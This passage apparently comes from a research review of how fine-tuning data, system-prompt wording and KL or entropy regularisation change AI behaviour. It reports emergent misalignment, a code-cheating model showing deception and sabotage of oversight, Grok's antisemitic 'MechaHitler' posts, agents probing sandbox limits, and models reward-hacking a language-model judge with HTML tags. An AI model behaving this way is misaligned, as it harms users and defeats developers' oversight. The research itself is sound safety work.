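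Bad medical advice, by contrast, made all 12 models misaligned, and it did so early enough in training that stopping beforehand always meant losing more than a tenth of the skill. This is partly because the test included questions about harm and safety, which are close to the subject of reckless medical advice. Vetter and colleagues also used bad medical, legal and security advice to produce misalignment rates of 17% to 35% in models with only 7 to 27 billion parameters. The low success rate with insecure code therefore doesn't show that small models are safe from other data.

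The role of model size is also disputed. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medical advice. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship, and the two newest models in their comparison changed least.

Models can become slightly misaligned even after training on harmless data. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences and another on crude toilet-related answers. The first gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time and the second 4.5%. A rate of a few percent after training on bad advice could therefore come partly from the data being odd rather than harmful.

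Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested whether misalignment and recovery are stable. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, recovery seemed almost immediate and permanent, because about 40 safe examples sharply reduced misalignment and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back.

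The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice could make the model misaligned again, so its resistance to further bad advice had clearly disappeared. They state in their abstract that rapid recovery also largely disappeared after this correction, but their detailed results still show the model recovering soon after it received safe data.

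They also looked for a sudden change in the direction of the parameter updates, which an earlier study had linked to the onset of misalignment. They saw one at step 200 of the first phase, but it did not match the change in behaviour and did not recur in later phases. This evidence comes from one model and mainly one dataset. It doesn't overturn Wang and colleagues' result with 120 examples, but it does mean that tests of how quickly a model recovers should control for answer length.

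Apparent recovery can also be incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations. The model then rarely gave misaligned answers to the standard questions, but with the Python-string prompt the rate was about 0.4%, around ten times the rate on the standard questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with that prompt. The good data had greatly reduced the misalignment, but a standard test was unlikely to detect what remained.

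### Warnings from features and training data

Persona features could warn developers earlier than tests of a model's answers. In Wang and colleagues' main set of fine-tuned models, the change in the toxic-persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. The feature also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks but scored zero on the main misalignment test. On other tests, that model showed more deception and sabotage of oversight, so the signal was not simply a false alarm.

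Using such a feature requires access to the model's internal activity and some idea what to look for. Wang and colleagues found theirs by starting with models they already knew were misaligned. When they searched using only the training data, the toxic persona and three sarcasm-related features still appeared among the 100 that had increased most, but someone would have had to recognise that these four mattered. Vetter and colleagues also found no correlation between how much a feature changed during fine-tuning and how strongly it could steer behaviour, so a large increase does not prove that a feature has influence.

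Other signals are available early in fine-tuning, or even before it starts. Nadaf found that the direction of the first training step predicted how the model's preference for misaligned answers would move on different questions over the next 375 steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. Most of this predictive power came from how easily any kind of training moved the model on each question, so it is a poor test of whether the data is harmful. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning can help predict its alignment score afterwards. Like Li and colleagues' distance measure, this could help developers choose test questions by indicating where misalignment is likely to appear.

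Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict whether a whole dataset would cause a particular kind of failure, such as deception or sycophancy. They built a benchmark of more than 5,000 forecasting questions from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. To make a forecast, a language model inspects the data and rates how strongly and broadly it encourages misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combines these ratings with how common the failure usually is and how often the target model already shows it.

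On stronger models and datasets that it had not seen, the forecaster compared cases where the failure appeared with cases where it did not, and ranked the failure case higher in about 80% of pairs. Random guessing would score 50%, and the best frontier model without this method scored 65%. On a balanced set of yes-or-no forecasts, the forecaster was right 69.7% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 did no better than chance.

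At that accuracy, a forecast can help developers decide which data to inspect or test on a small model first, but it isn't enough to establish that a dataset is safe. Chen and colleagues also used the forecaster's ratings to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a real collection of training conversations. In most cases, models trained on the remaining data gave fewer misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions, but in an audit based on open-ended conversations, they did little better than models trained on the full collection.

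## System prompts: the Grok incident and controlled rewording tests

A developer can change a system prompt in minutes, without retraining the model, which is how OpenAI first reduced GPT-4o's sycophancy. A bad instruction can take effect just as fast. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began praising Adolf Hitler in public, and xAI traced the change to three lines of old instructions.

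### Sixteen hours in July

Users of Musk's social network X can tag Grok in a post and get a short public reply. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update restored outdated instructions, according to the xAI statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). These instructions affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. NDTV's *We Deeply Apologise* reports that xAI described the fault as unrelated to the language model itself, so the model's parameters presumably did not change.

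The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 pm on 8 July. That day, Grok wrote that people with surnames like Steinberg kept turning up in extreme left-wing activism. When a user asked which historical figure would best deal with the problem, it named Hitler, and it also adopted the name "MechaHitler". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the remarks about surnames followed a provocation by a troll account named Cindy Steinberg. Musk later said that Grok had been too compliant and too eager to please. But Engadget reported that some of the Nazi references were unprompted.

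xAI paused Grok's replies that evening, removed the old instructions and published the new system prompt. None of these accounts gives the share of replies that went wrong, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Finding the lines by removing them

xAI identified the lines through ablation, which means removing part of a system to see what changes. Testers delete a line from the prompt, leave the rest alone, give the bot the same posts again and check whether the offensive replies stop. xAI concluded that three lines were responsible. One instructed Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending "politically correct" people. Another asked it to pick up a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its response. The third asked for engaging, human-sounding replies that didn't repeat what the post already said. Together the lines are only 55 words long.

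Removing one line at a time can mislead testers when several lines affect the behaviour. If the bot misbehaves only when all three lines are present, removing any one stops the misbehaviour, so each looks like the sole cause. If any one line is enough, removing one changes nothing, so testers have to remove several at once or add each line separately to a prompt that has none of them. They also need many replies, because a language model's answers vary. If 1% of replies are offensive, a sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including at least one offensive reply, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. xAI said it ran multiple ablations and experiments, but its explanation gives no numbers, only the lines and their effects.

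None of the three lines mentions hatred or instructs Grok to drop its values. xAI said they led the bot to ignore its core values in some circumstances to make a reply engaging. It said the instruction about tone, in particular, made Grok prioritise matching earlier posts in the thread over responding responsibly or refusing.

In a thread about baseball, the same lines would probably produce a chatty reply. In a hateful thread, a refusal goes against all three lines because it is guarded and dull and doesn't match the tone, while a reply that joins in satisfies them. On this reading, the lines narrow the margin between refusing and joining in mainly where users are already being hateful, so testers who asked only ordinary questions might have noticed nothing wrong.

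xAI also said that the lines reinforced leanings that users had already triggered, including hate speech in the same thread. Reinforcement of this kind can create a threshold even if each reply changes only slightly. Suppose, for example, that each post in a thread is 0.9 times as hostile as the one before. After ten steps, hostility has fallen to about 35% of its starting level. If a new instruction raises the factor to 1.1, hostility instead grows to 2.6 times its starting level. The change from fading to growing happens where the factor passes 1.

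### The public edit

Early reports blamed a different edit, to Grok's public system prompt. According to Czopek, xAI made this edit over the weekend of 4 July, telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, adds that Grok had to be able to substantiate such claims. He cites an expert who dates the change to Monday 7 July, the same day as the hidden update. Both articles appeared before xAI disclosed the role of the old instructions late on 11 July.

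The two explanations overlap because the public edit and one of the three old lines both encouraged Grok to cause offence. Both changes were in force during the 16 hours, so timing can't separate the explanations either.

The New York Times gathered some evidence about the effect of xAI's public edits by putting questions from an ideology survey to Grok and tracking its answers over time. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right and about a third had moved to the left, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* attributes most of the changes to simple prompt edits. For example, after xAI added the "politically incorrect" instruction, Grok claimed that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016. The edit probably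 tilted Grok's politics, but survey answers don't show what it would do in a hateful thread.

Individual answers from Grok could reverse completely while its answers overall remained mixed. WUSF (2025) reports that Grok first named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilization. Musk promised to fix this by morning, and the answer changed to "low fertility rates".

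After the antisemitic posts, xAI removed the permission to be politically incorrect from Grok 3's prompt. But Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July, had a similar permission for well-supported statements, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. This suggests that xAI didn't consider the permission dangerous on its own. Grok 4 is a different model, though, so its behaviour can't show what the permission did to Grok 3.

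It is therefore unclear whether the old lines would have caused the posts without the public edit. xAI could find out by testing all 16 combinations of the three old lines and the public edit. With 300 replies to the same hateful threads from each version, the test would need only 4,800 short replies and no training. The underlying model also matters, so the same 55 words might have little effect on another company's model. Experts told Czopek that Grok's training had probably contributed to the posts, and one pointed out that Grok had learned partly from posts on X.

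### Same meaning, different words

Controlled experiments can change only the wording of a system prompt. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten language models the files of an imaginary public service, such as a hospital planning its wards, and let them act for up to 50 turns in each of 2,400 runs. Three system prompts left the agent free, including "Do what you want." A fourth asked for a short text file summarising the directory. With the free prompts, agents read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a file or chose a task in only 18.7%. With the explicit task, they produced something in 86.0% of runs but read the records in only half.

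Kozachek and Srivastava also tried the prompt "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing", which has eleven words, as does the prompt that asks for a summary. With this prompt, the nine models they could compare directly produced something in 19% of runs, against 17% with the free prompts. Naming a task reversed what most of the agents did, but pointing them towards the work changed almost nothing.

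The rewording test used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and replaced the free prompts with sentences that meant the same, such as "It is entirely up to you what you do." In a nearly empty set of folders, one model's boundary probing (testing the limits of the environment) fell from 2.7–3.7 turns per run to 0.0–0.1. In the main experiment, boundary probing was mostly reasoning about blocked software imports, with few attempts to escape.

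Rewording the prompts affected the type of outcome less than how often it occurred. In 320 runs with reworded prompts in the public-service scenarios, any files Llama wrote were boilerplate, such as a generic template, and any files Qwen wrote agreed with the records. But Llama produced something in anywhere from 30% to 100% of runs, depending on the wording and the scenario. In the education scenario, Qwen stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original wording, in none with one rewording and in all with another. Those two rewordings had the same meaning, although each was run only ten times.

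Some apparent effects of wording may be chance. In the city government scenario, Llama produced something in 53% of runs with "Do what you want." and in 80% to 100% with the two rewordings. When Kozachek and Srivastava later repeated the original prompt, Llama produced something in 100% of runs, so the rewording may have made no difference. They repeated only this prompt in this scenario, so we can't tell how much of the fall in boundary probing was also chance.

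### Prompts that pull in opposite directions

*HumanAgencyBench* measures how well chatbots support people's control over their own lives, for example by correcting misinformation or leaving important decisions to the user. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, checked how much the scores depend on the system prompt. They gave nine models from 2026 the same 600 tests under four conditions, and another language model graded the answers. One condition had no system prompt, and another asked for a helpful, accurate and respectful assistant. The "autonomy" prompt asked the model to support the user's autonomy, and the "direct" prompt asked it to follow requests efficiently without unnecessary caveats or questions. The scores of five of the models, out of 100, show the pattern:

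| Model | Direct | No prompt | Helpful | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1 | 72.9 | 73.9 | 78.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.3 | 71.3 | 69.1 | 83.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.5 | 44.2 | 47.7 | 56.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 39.6 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25.1 | 31.9 | 30.9 | 41.3 |

All nine models scored lowest with the direct prompt and highest with the autonomy prompt. The difference ranged from 6.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 21.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The helpful prompt changed scores by at most 3.9 points. The two Claude models took the top two places in every condition, at least 21.4 points ahead of every other model. But models with similar scores changed places. Sonnet led Opus with the direct prompt but trailed it with the autonomy prompt, so a buyer who picked the top scorer would switch models.

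The averages combine behaviours with very different gaps. The mean gap between the autonomy and direct prompts was 30.1 points for leaving important decisions to the user (51.4 for DeepSeek V3.2), but only 2.8 for correcting misinformation. A gap of 51.4 points on 100 tests could mean either that DeepSeek reversed its answer completely on about half of them or that it became somewhat more cautious on nearly all.

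The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, was much more sensitive to small changes in wording. It scored 66.9% for asking clarifying questions, but that score fell with almost any addition to the query, even a word limit or a request to act as a helpful assistant. Sturgeon and colleagues did not retest that model, and their newer tests suggest that such sensitivity isn't typical.

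In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) had eight models play the dictator game, in which one player receives a sum of money and decides alone how much to give to another. Most system prompts don't mention this kind of choice. The researchers tested each model with eight system prompts: one empty, three very short, and four longer ones from the chatbots of DeepSeek, Anthropic, xAI and Google. They ran each combination of model and prompt up to 100 times, using ten versions of the request with ten repeats each.

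Most models usually split the money evenly. The short prompts changed little, except with Mixtral. DeepSeek's and Grok's prompts each made several models markedly more generous, while Claude's had no significant effect, so length alone can't explain the shifts. Tiny differences in the request could matter as well. Gemini gave away far more when the researchers wrote the currency as "BTC" rather than "Bitcoin", even though the two mean the same thing. However, each model also judged its own answers, so errors in reading the splits could have added to the differences between models.

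### Adding instructed agents one by one

In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) ran the experiment closest to a gradual weight sweep, varying how many agents in a group received an instruction. Ten copies of a language model played residents of a closed facility, where an authority figure applied increasingly coercive and sexual pressure over 15 turns. The instruction, about 200 tokens long, was to refuse to take part in harm, protect vulnerable people and keep reasoning ethically. Fukui ran 1,174 simulations in 16 languages, with 0%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the agents instructed.

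Fukui scored each group on indices of collective pathology and dissociation. The pathology index rose with private monologue and sexual content and fell with protective talk. The dissociation index rose with monologue and protective talk and fell with sexual content. To look for a threshold, Fukui compared a straight line through the results with a line that could bend at 50%. The bent line had to beat the straight one by more than 2 points on AIC, a measure that rewards a good fit and penalises complexity. The differences were 1.5 for pathology and −1.9 for dissociation, so neither met the standard. An earlier pilot had suggested a threshold, but it had only two runs at each setting.

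This is evidence against a tipping point at which enough instructed agents suddenly change the whole group. But we can learn little from it about how an individual agent responds to a prompt, because each agent received either the whole instruction or none of it. For example, a group could contain ten copies of the agent from the three-plan example, each with a speed weight of either 0.49 or 0.51. Moving one copy from 0.49 to 0.51 flips its choice and raises the group's average speed by 0.8. Moving all ten, one at a time, raises the average in a straight line, even though each copy's choice flips abruptly.

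The test could also miss a bend elsewhere in the range. In a smaller study with 150 runs, Fukui found that 38% of the improvement in English came from instructing the first two agents. In Japanese, about half of the change came from instructing the last two. With 15 runs at each setting, these differences could be noise, and Fukui found no significant curve in either language.

The direction of the effect varied more than its shape. In that smaller study, instructing all the agents lowered the pathology index in English from 1.27 to −1.22 but raised it in Japanese from −0.52 to 1.00. Across the 16 languages, the index fell in eight and rose in the other eight, though the average effect in the second group was close to zero. The difference between the two groups came from private monologue rather than sexual content, so a rise in the index doesn't mean that agents behaved more abusively. The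 improvement in English appeared in all three models that Fukui tried, while the reversal in Japanese depended on the model.

### Weights or roles

The size of an edit is a poor guide to how much behaviour changes. Instructions that name a particular task or reply can have very large effects, as the summary prompt did. In May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and taxes. Czopek reports that xAI blamed an unauthorised edit that directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. General encouragement, such as a request to be helpful, mostly changed scores only slightly. The July lines named no political topic, but they tied Grok's replies to posts that xAI didn't control, so their effect could range from mild to extreme depending on the thread.

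If an instruction acts like an objective weight, it should matter most when the model is almost evenly split between two behaviours. An instruction that multiplies the odds of a behaviour by seven, for example, raises it from 50% of replies to 88%, but from 1% to only about 7%. Qwen's requests for an instruction fit this pattern, since they started at 60% and went to 0% or 100% after neutral rewordings. An instruction should also mainly affect whatever it mentions. In the tests by Sturgeon and colleagues, the effect was largest for important decisions, which the autonomy prompt explicitly mentions, and smallest for misinformation, which neither prompt mentions.

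Changing the model's role would affect many behaviours at once, including some that the instruction doesn't mention, because the model would be imitating a different kind of speaker. Researchers have found persona features in fine-tuned models, which makes this plausible. Prompts for general chat assistants also changed how models divided money in the dictator game, which is slight evidence for the same effect. The old lines in Grok's prompt come close to describing a role too, an outspoken human poster on X.

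But Grok could have produced many of the same posts just by copying what was already in the thread. If it was only mirroring its users, it should behave normally in a new thread without hateful posts, whereas if it had taken on a new role, it should stay hostile. The unprompted Nazi references are evidence for a change of role, provided they appeared in neutral threads.

Even the name "MechaHitler" is weak evidence that Grok had taken on a new role. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation of a later problem with Grok 4. The model had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found a viral meme about the earlier incident. xAI then edited the system prompt again, telling Grok to base its responses on its own independent analysis.

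## Entropy and KL regularisation: replacing a jump with a slope

The agent in the three-plan example jumps at *w* = 0.5 because it always takes the top-scoring plan. Developers can remove the jump by adding a term to the training objective, usually a bonus for randomness or a KL penalty, so that the best policy spreads its probability over several options. Adding a term that restrains the policy in this way is called regularisation.

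### A bonus for randomness

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. It is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over all the options, which is 0 if one option has all the probability and about 1.10 (ln 3) if three options are equally likely. With an entropy bonus, the agent maximises

average score + τ × entropy,

where τ is the temperature.

Suppose the agent moves a tiny amount of probability from Careful to Fast. Per unit moved, the average score changes by Fast's score minus Careful's, and the entropy changes by ln(*p*(Careful) / *p*(Fast)). At the best policy the two effects cancel, because otherwise the agent could gain by moving probability one way or the other. So

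ln(*p*(Fast) / *p*(Careful)) = (score of Fast − score of Careful) / τ.

The same holds for every pair of options, so each option's probability is proportional to exp(score/τ). This is the softmax rule from the first section. As the scores change, the probabilities shift gradually at a temperature τ of 1 and almost jump at 0.01. With the bonus included in the training objective, the policy that follows this rule scores highest.

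This smoothness lowers the agent's score. At *w* = 0.51, it averages 0.19 less than the best plan at temperature 1, and 0.03 less at temperature 0.1. The loss can't exceed τ times the logarithm of the number of options, because beyond that the agent would do better by always taking the best plan. For three plans the limit is 1.10τ. For a language model choosing among 100,000 tokens it is about 11.5τ per token, which is a lot if a correct answer scores only 1.

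### A penalty for leaving the base distribution

With a KL penalty, the agent maximises

average score − β × KL divergence,

where the divergence is the average of ln(new probability / base probability) under the new policy. The same argument as before gives

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(score/β).

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a short proof that the KL penalty is an entropy bonus plus a second term, which adds β × ln(base probability) to each option's score. If all options have the same base probability, only the entropy bonus has any effect.

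The trusted operator in the first section chose Middle 90% of the time and the other two plans 5% each. Since ln(90/5) is 2.89, the penalty adds 2.89β to Middle's score relative to the other two. At β = 1, Middle's effective score rises from 5.5 to 8.39, well above the 6 that Fast and Careful score at the tie. At β = 0.1, it rises only to 5.79, still below 6.

| Method | Strength (τ or β) | Fast at *w* = 0.49 | Fast at *w* = 0.51 | Middle at both | Average score lost |
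|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | 1 | 35.3% | 41.5% | 23.2% | 0.19 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.1 | 16.8% | 83.0% | 0.3% | 0.03 |
| KL penalty | 1 | 7.1% | 8.4% | 84.5% | 0.50 |
| KL penalty | 0.1 | 16.1% | 79.6% | 4.3% | 0.05 |

At a strength of 0.1, the two methods give almost the same steep slope. At a strength of 1, the KL penalty nearly removes the effect of the weight, but the agent scores hardly better than the operator it imitates, who loses 0.53.

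The penalty also moves the jumps in behaviour of an agent that always takes its most probable plan. With β = 1, the agent switches from Careful to Middle at about 0.20 and from Middle to Fast at about 0.80, so it chooses Middle at both 0.49 and 0.51. Improving Middle itself would have a similar effect.

A base distribution that favours Fast or Careful shifts the weight at which the agent is equally likely to choose either one. If the operator had chosen Fast 1% of the time and Careful 9%, that weight would be *w* = 0.514 with β = 0.1, and 0.637 with β = 1. The slope would be no gentler, because the log-odds would still change by 0.16/β for each 0.01 of weight.

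Pass/fail rewards create many exact ties. Xu describes the KL penalty as a tie-breaker that favours the policy closest to the base model. More precisely, two answers with the same reward keep the relative probabilities they had in the base model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that this is true at every value of β, so weakening the penalty does not make a good answer that the base model rarely gives more likely relative to equally rewarded answers that it gives often.

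### How far a small change can move the policy

Xu proves a limit on how much an entropy-regularised policy can change. If no reward changes by more than δ, the total probability that moves between options in any state is at most

δ / (2τ(1 − γ)),

where γ is the discount factor. In the three-plan example, γ is 0, and going from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the scores of Fast and Careful by 0.16 each. At temperature 1, the limit is 8 percentage points and the actual shift is about 6. At 0.1, the limit is 80 points and the shift 66. At 0.01, the limit is 800 points, which rules out nothing.

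The limit is also weak for long tasks. With γ = 0.99 and a temperature of 0.1, it still lets a reward change of 0.001 move half of the probability, and an agent can come close to that. Suppose an agent chooses once between two endless jobs, and every reward rises by 0.001 in the first job and falls by 0.001 in the second. The gap in value changes by 0.2 and the log-odds by 2, which can raise the probability of choosing the first job from 27% to 73%.

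A temperature of 1 would reduce the permitted shift to 5 points, but the agent would then receive a bonus of up to 0.69 each time it chose randomly between two actions. That is most of the reward for a correct answer under pass/fail scoring.

The result is more favourable for a chatbot that receives one reward for each finished answer. In *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove that if no reward changes by more than δ, the probability of any answer under the KL-penalised optimum changes by a factor of at most exp(2δ/β). They were studying whether a trained model could reveal any one person's data, which is also a question about sensitivity because a model protects privacy if changing one entry in its training data hardly changes its behaviour.

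With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the factor is 1.02 however long the answer is, because the reward for the whole answer changes by 0.001, whereas in Xu's setting each of many rewards can change by that much. When regularisation is weak, the guarantee is worthless, because with β = 0.001 and δ = 0.01 the permitted factor is 485 million. GX-Chen and colleagues make the same point about diversity. At β = 0.001, the optimum has effectively one solution, since an answer that scores 0.01 more than an equally common rival becomes 22,000 times as likely.

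Zhang and colleagues extend their result to reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers. If the comparisons cover every feature the reward model uses, the effect of changing one person's label shrinks in proportion to both the number of labels and the strength of the penalty. The proof assumes a linear reward model and an exactly optimal policy. The further a trained policy is from optimal, the weaker the guarantee.

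### Smooth probabilities, extreme outcomes

Individual outcomes can remain extreme even when the probabilities change gradually. At temperature 1 and *w* = 0.51, the agent with the entropy bonus chooses Fast or Careful on 77% of jobs, so most jobs still score 2 on one objective. Like the coin-tossing mixture policy, it is moderate only on average. The agent with a KL penalty of the same strength chooses an extreme plan on only 15% of jobs, because the operator it imitates prefers Middle. If the operator had tossed a coin between Fast and Careful, the penalty would have kept the agent choosing those extremes instead.

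Xu describes a related drawback in language models, where a policy that spreads its probability can produce less decisive text and will sometimes give a flawed or invented answer that the reward barely penalises. The penalty also leaves some probability on every option that had some in the base distribution. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* presents this as an advantage because it stops a model from collapsing onto a single answer, but harmful options keep some probability too.

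Protection against rare harmful actions depends heavily on β. Suppose the base model takes a harmful action once in a million times and a faulty reward function scores that action 1 point higher than its alternatives. The optimal policy takes the action 2.2% of the time with β = 0.1 and 99.8% with β = 0.05. β is therefore one more weight that a developer has to set. Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2021) similarly treat closeness to a reference policy as an objective that competes with the task reward.

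### When the reward has extreme errors

A KL penalty is meant to keep a policy near behaviour for which the reward is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but not exponentially rare. Some policies then earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the base model, even though their answers are no better than the base model's.

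For example, suppose the chance that a base model's answer scores above *t* is 1/*t*³, and that all the very high scores are grading errors. A score above 10,000 occurs once in a trillion answers. A policy that produces such a score once in every thousand answers, and otherwise behaves like the base model, gains at least 10 in average reward at a KL divergence of about 0.02. If the scores are above a million instead, one such answer in 100,000 is enough for the same gain, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003. A policy can therefore get the same gain with less divergence by exploiting grading errors more rarely but for higher scores. With such rewards, the formula for the optimum does not apply, because the average of exp(score/β) is infinite.

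If scores instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50. Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises the optimal policy's true quality without limit, provided that true quality has no upper limit and errors are light-tailed and independent of it. They doubt that errors are independent in practice.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, and their rewards looked mostly light-tailed. It also searched for token sequences that Starling scored unusually highly. The best ones were so improbable that using them for 1% of answers would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the reward by only 0.026. Both models are old and small, so these results are weak evidence about newer ones. Capping the reward removes the problem of heavy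 tails, and pass/fail rewards are already capped, although a model can still exploit their errors.

Small changes in an agent's actions can also add up. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, includes a glucose-monitoring task in which policies with similar action probabilities led to very different glucose levels in patients. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise changes in how often the agent reaches each state, such as a given glucose level. Across five environments, with five random seeds each, this consistently worked better than penalising changes in action probabilities. The two penalties are the same when the agent makes only one choice, so the difference matters for agents that act over many steps.

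Kwa and colleagues reply that a KL penalty on states has the same weakness with heavy tails. But Laidlaw and colleagues also tried chi-squared divergence, which often worked better than KL. It adds up (new probability − base probability)² / base probability over all outcomes, so it penalises making a very rare outcome common much more heavily than KL does. In the example with the grading errors, the chi-squared penalty is about a million for scores above 10,000 and 100 million for scores above a million. Cheating more rarely for larger rewards therefore increases the penalty instead of reducing it. This works because the scores in the example have a finite variance, and it could fail with even heavier tails.

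### Who still uses the penalties

Developers have increasingly dropped the KL penalty when training models on tasks with checkable answers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) cites the developers of the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples, while the Kimi team kept the penalty for stability. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and maths problems, removed it because two GPUs did not have enough memory to hold a second copy of the model as a reference. *DeepTool* (2026) keeps the penalty in its equations but sets its coefficient to 0.0.

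The penalty can slow learning. In *APO* (2025), a model trained without it was better at reasoning than the penalised model for most of the run, but later got worse while the penalised model kept improving. The penalised model also did consistently better on general tests. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO without the penalty collapsed when the only reward came at the end of a task. This paper's penalty compares the policy with a recent version of itself, so it limits each update but not the total distance from the starting model.

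*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a compromise that keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with the current one, because otherwise the penalty comes to dominate and learning stalls. According to the formula for the optimum, resetting the reference this way makes the slope steeper. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(score/β) again, so the optimum after *i* rounds is the same as with a single penalty of strength β/*i*, as Ackermann and colleagues note. In the three-plan example, ten rounds at β = 0.1 would raise the odds of Fast over Careful at *w* = 0.51 from five to one to nine million to one. Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, though. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, lowering β did not produce results as good as resetting the reference.

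Policies can also lose their randomness when rewards don't differ. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse onto a few outcomes to the goal of maximising average reward, which a KL penalty can counteract only if developers tune it carefully. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that noise in training is another cause. They analysed a model that trains repeatedly on its own answers and gets the same reward for all of them. On average its parameters don't change, but under certain conditions its expected entropy falls with each update. Entropy also fell when they gave every answer a reward of −1, even though this punishes common answers most often.

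If two answers are tied, such a model can drift towards either one by chance, so two runs with identical rewards may end up favouring different answers. Huang and colleagues propose penalising only changes in the relative probabilities of correct answers. This preserves variety among correct answers while leaving the model freer to stop giving wrong ones.

A developer who uses a KL penalty may not get the policy that the formula predicts. Nobody can add up the divergence over every possible answer, so training programs estimate it from the answers the model writes. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared four common ways of doing this, and only one pushes the model in the right direction on average. Another has an average effect of zero, so in theory it doesn't restrain the model however large β is. In tests on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters,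 it made training unstable at several settings. The version that GRPO usually uses was stable, but it does not optimise the intended objective. The correct version produced models that did better on both maths and unfamiliar subjects.

### Whether the penalties reduce sensitivity

The most useful evidence comes from an experiment in which Ackermann and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models on school maths problems with two different graders. One was a fixed rule that checked the final answer, and the other was a language model that knew the correct answer and gave a score from 1 to 5. Both were supposed to reward the same thing. The researchers compared training without regularisation, with a KL penalty, and with gradient regularisation, which steers training towards parameter settings where small changes in the parameters hardly affect the reward. The model with 1.5 billion parameters,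 which solved 37.5% of the problems before training, ended up with these accuracies:

| Regularisation | Rule as grader | Language model as grader | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 1.9% | 71.0 |
| KL penalty | 72.4% | 55.5% | 16.9 |
| Gradient regularisation | 75.7% | 67.8% | 7.9 |

Without regularisation, changing the grader ruined the model. It had learned to fool the judge, and the researchers saw models filling their answers with brackets and HTML tags. The KL penalty prevented most of the damage. For a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the differences were smaller but in the same order, at 31.4, 20.0 and 15.2 points. The KL penalty also lowered that model's accuracy under the rule from 52.1% to 44.2%.

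The results for the larger model appear to come from single runs, so chance could account for some of the gaps between methods, but it is unlikely to explain the fall to 1.9%. The change of grader was also not small in the sense of Xu's theorem, since the judge could give high scores to answers that the rule would have failed. The experiment therefore shows that a KL penalty can limit the harm from a badly wrong reward, but not that it smooths the response to a slight change. Researchers could test this by blending the two graders in small steps and repeating the training at several values of β. If the formula holds, doubling β should halve the shift in log-odds at each step.

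The formula also suggests why the penalty worked so well here. A base model almost never answers a maths problem with a string of HTML tags, so moving towards such answers greatly increases the KL divergence. But ordinary chat models already flatter people some of the time, so a reward that slightly favours flattery can make it much more common before a KL penalty becomes large.

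## Quantilizers: sampling from the best fraction of ordinary behaviour

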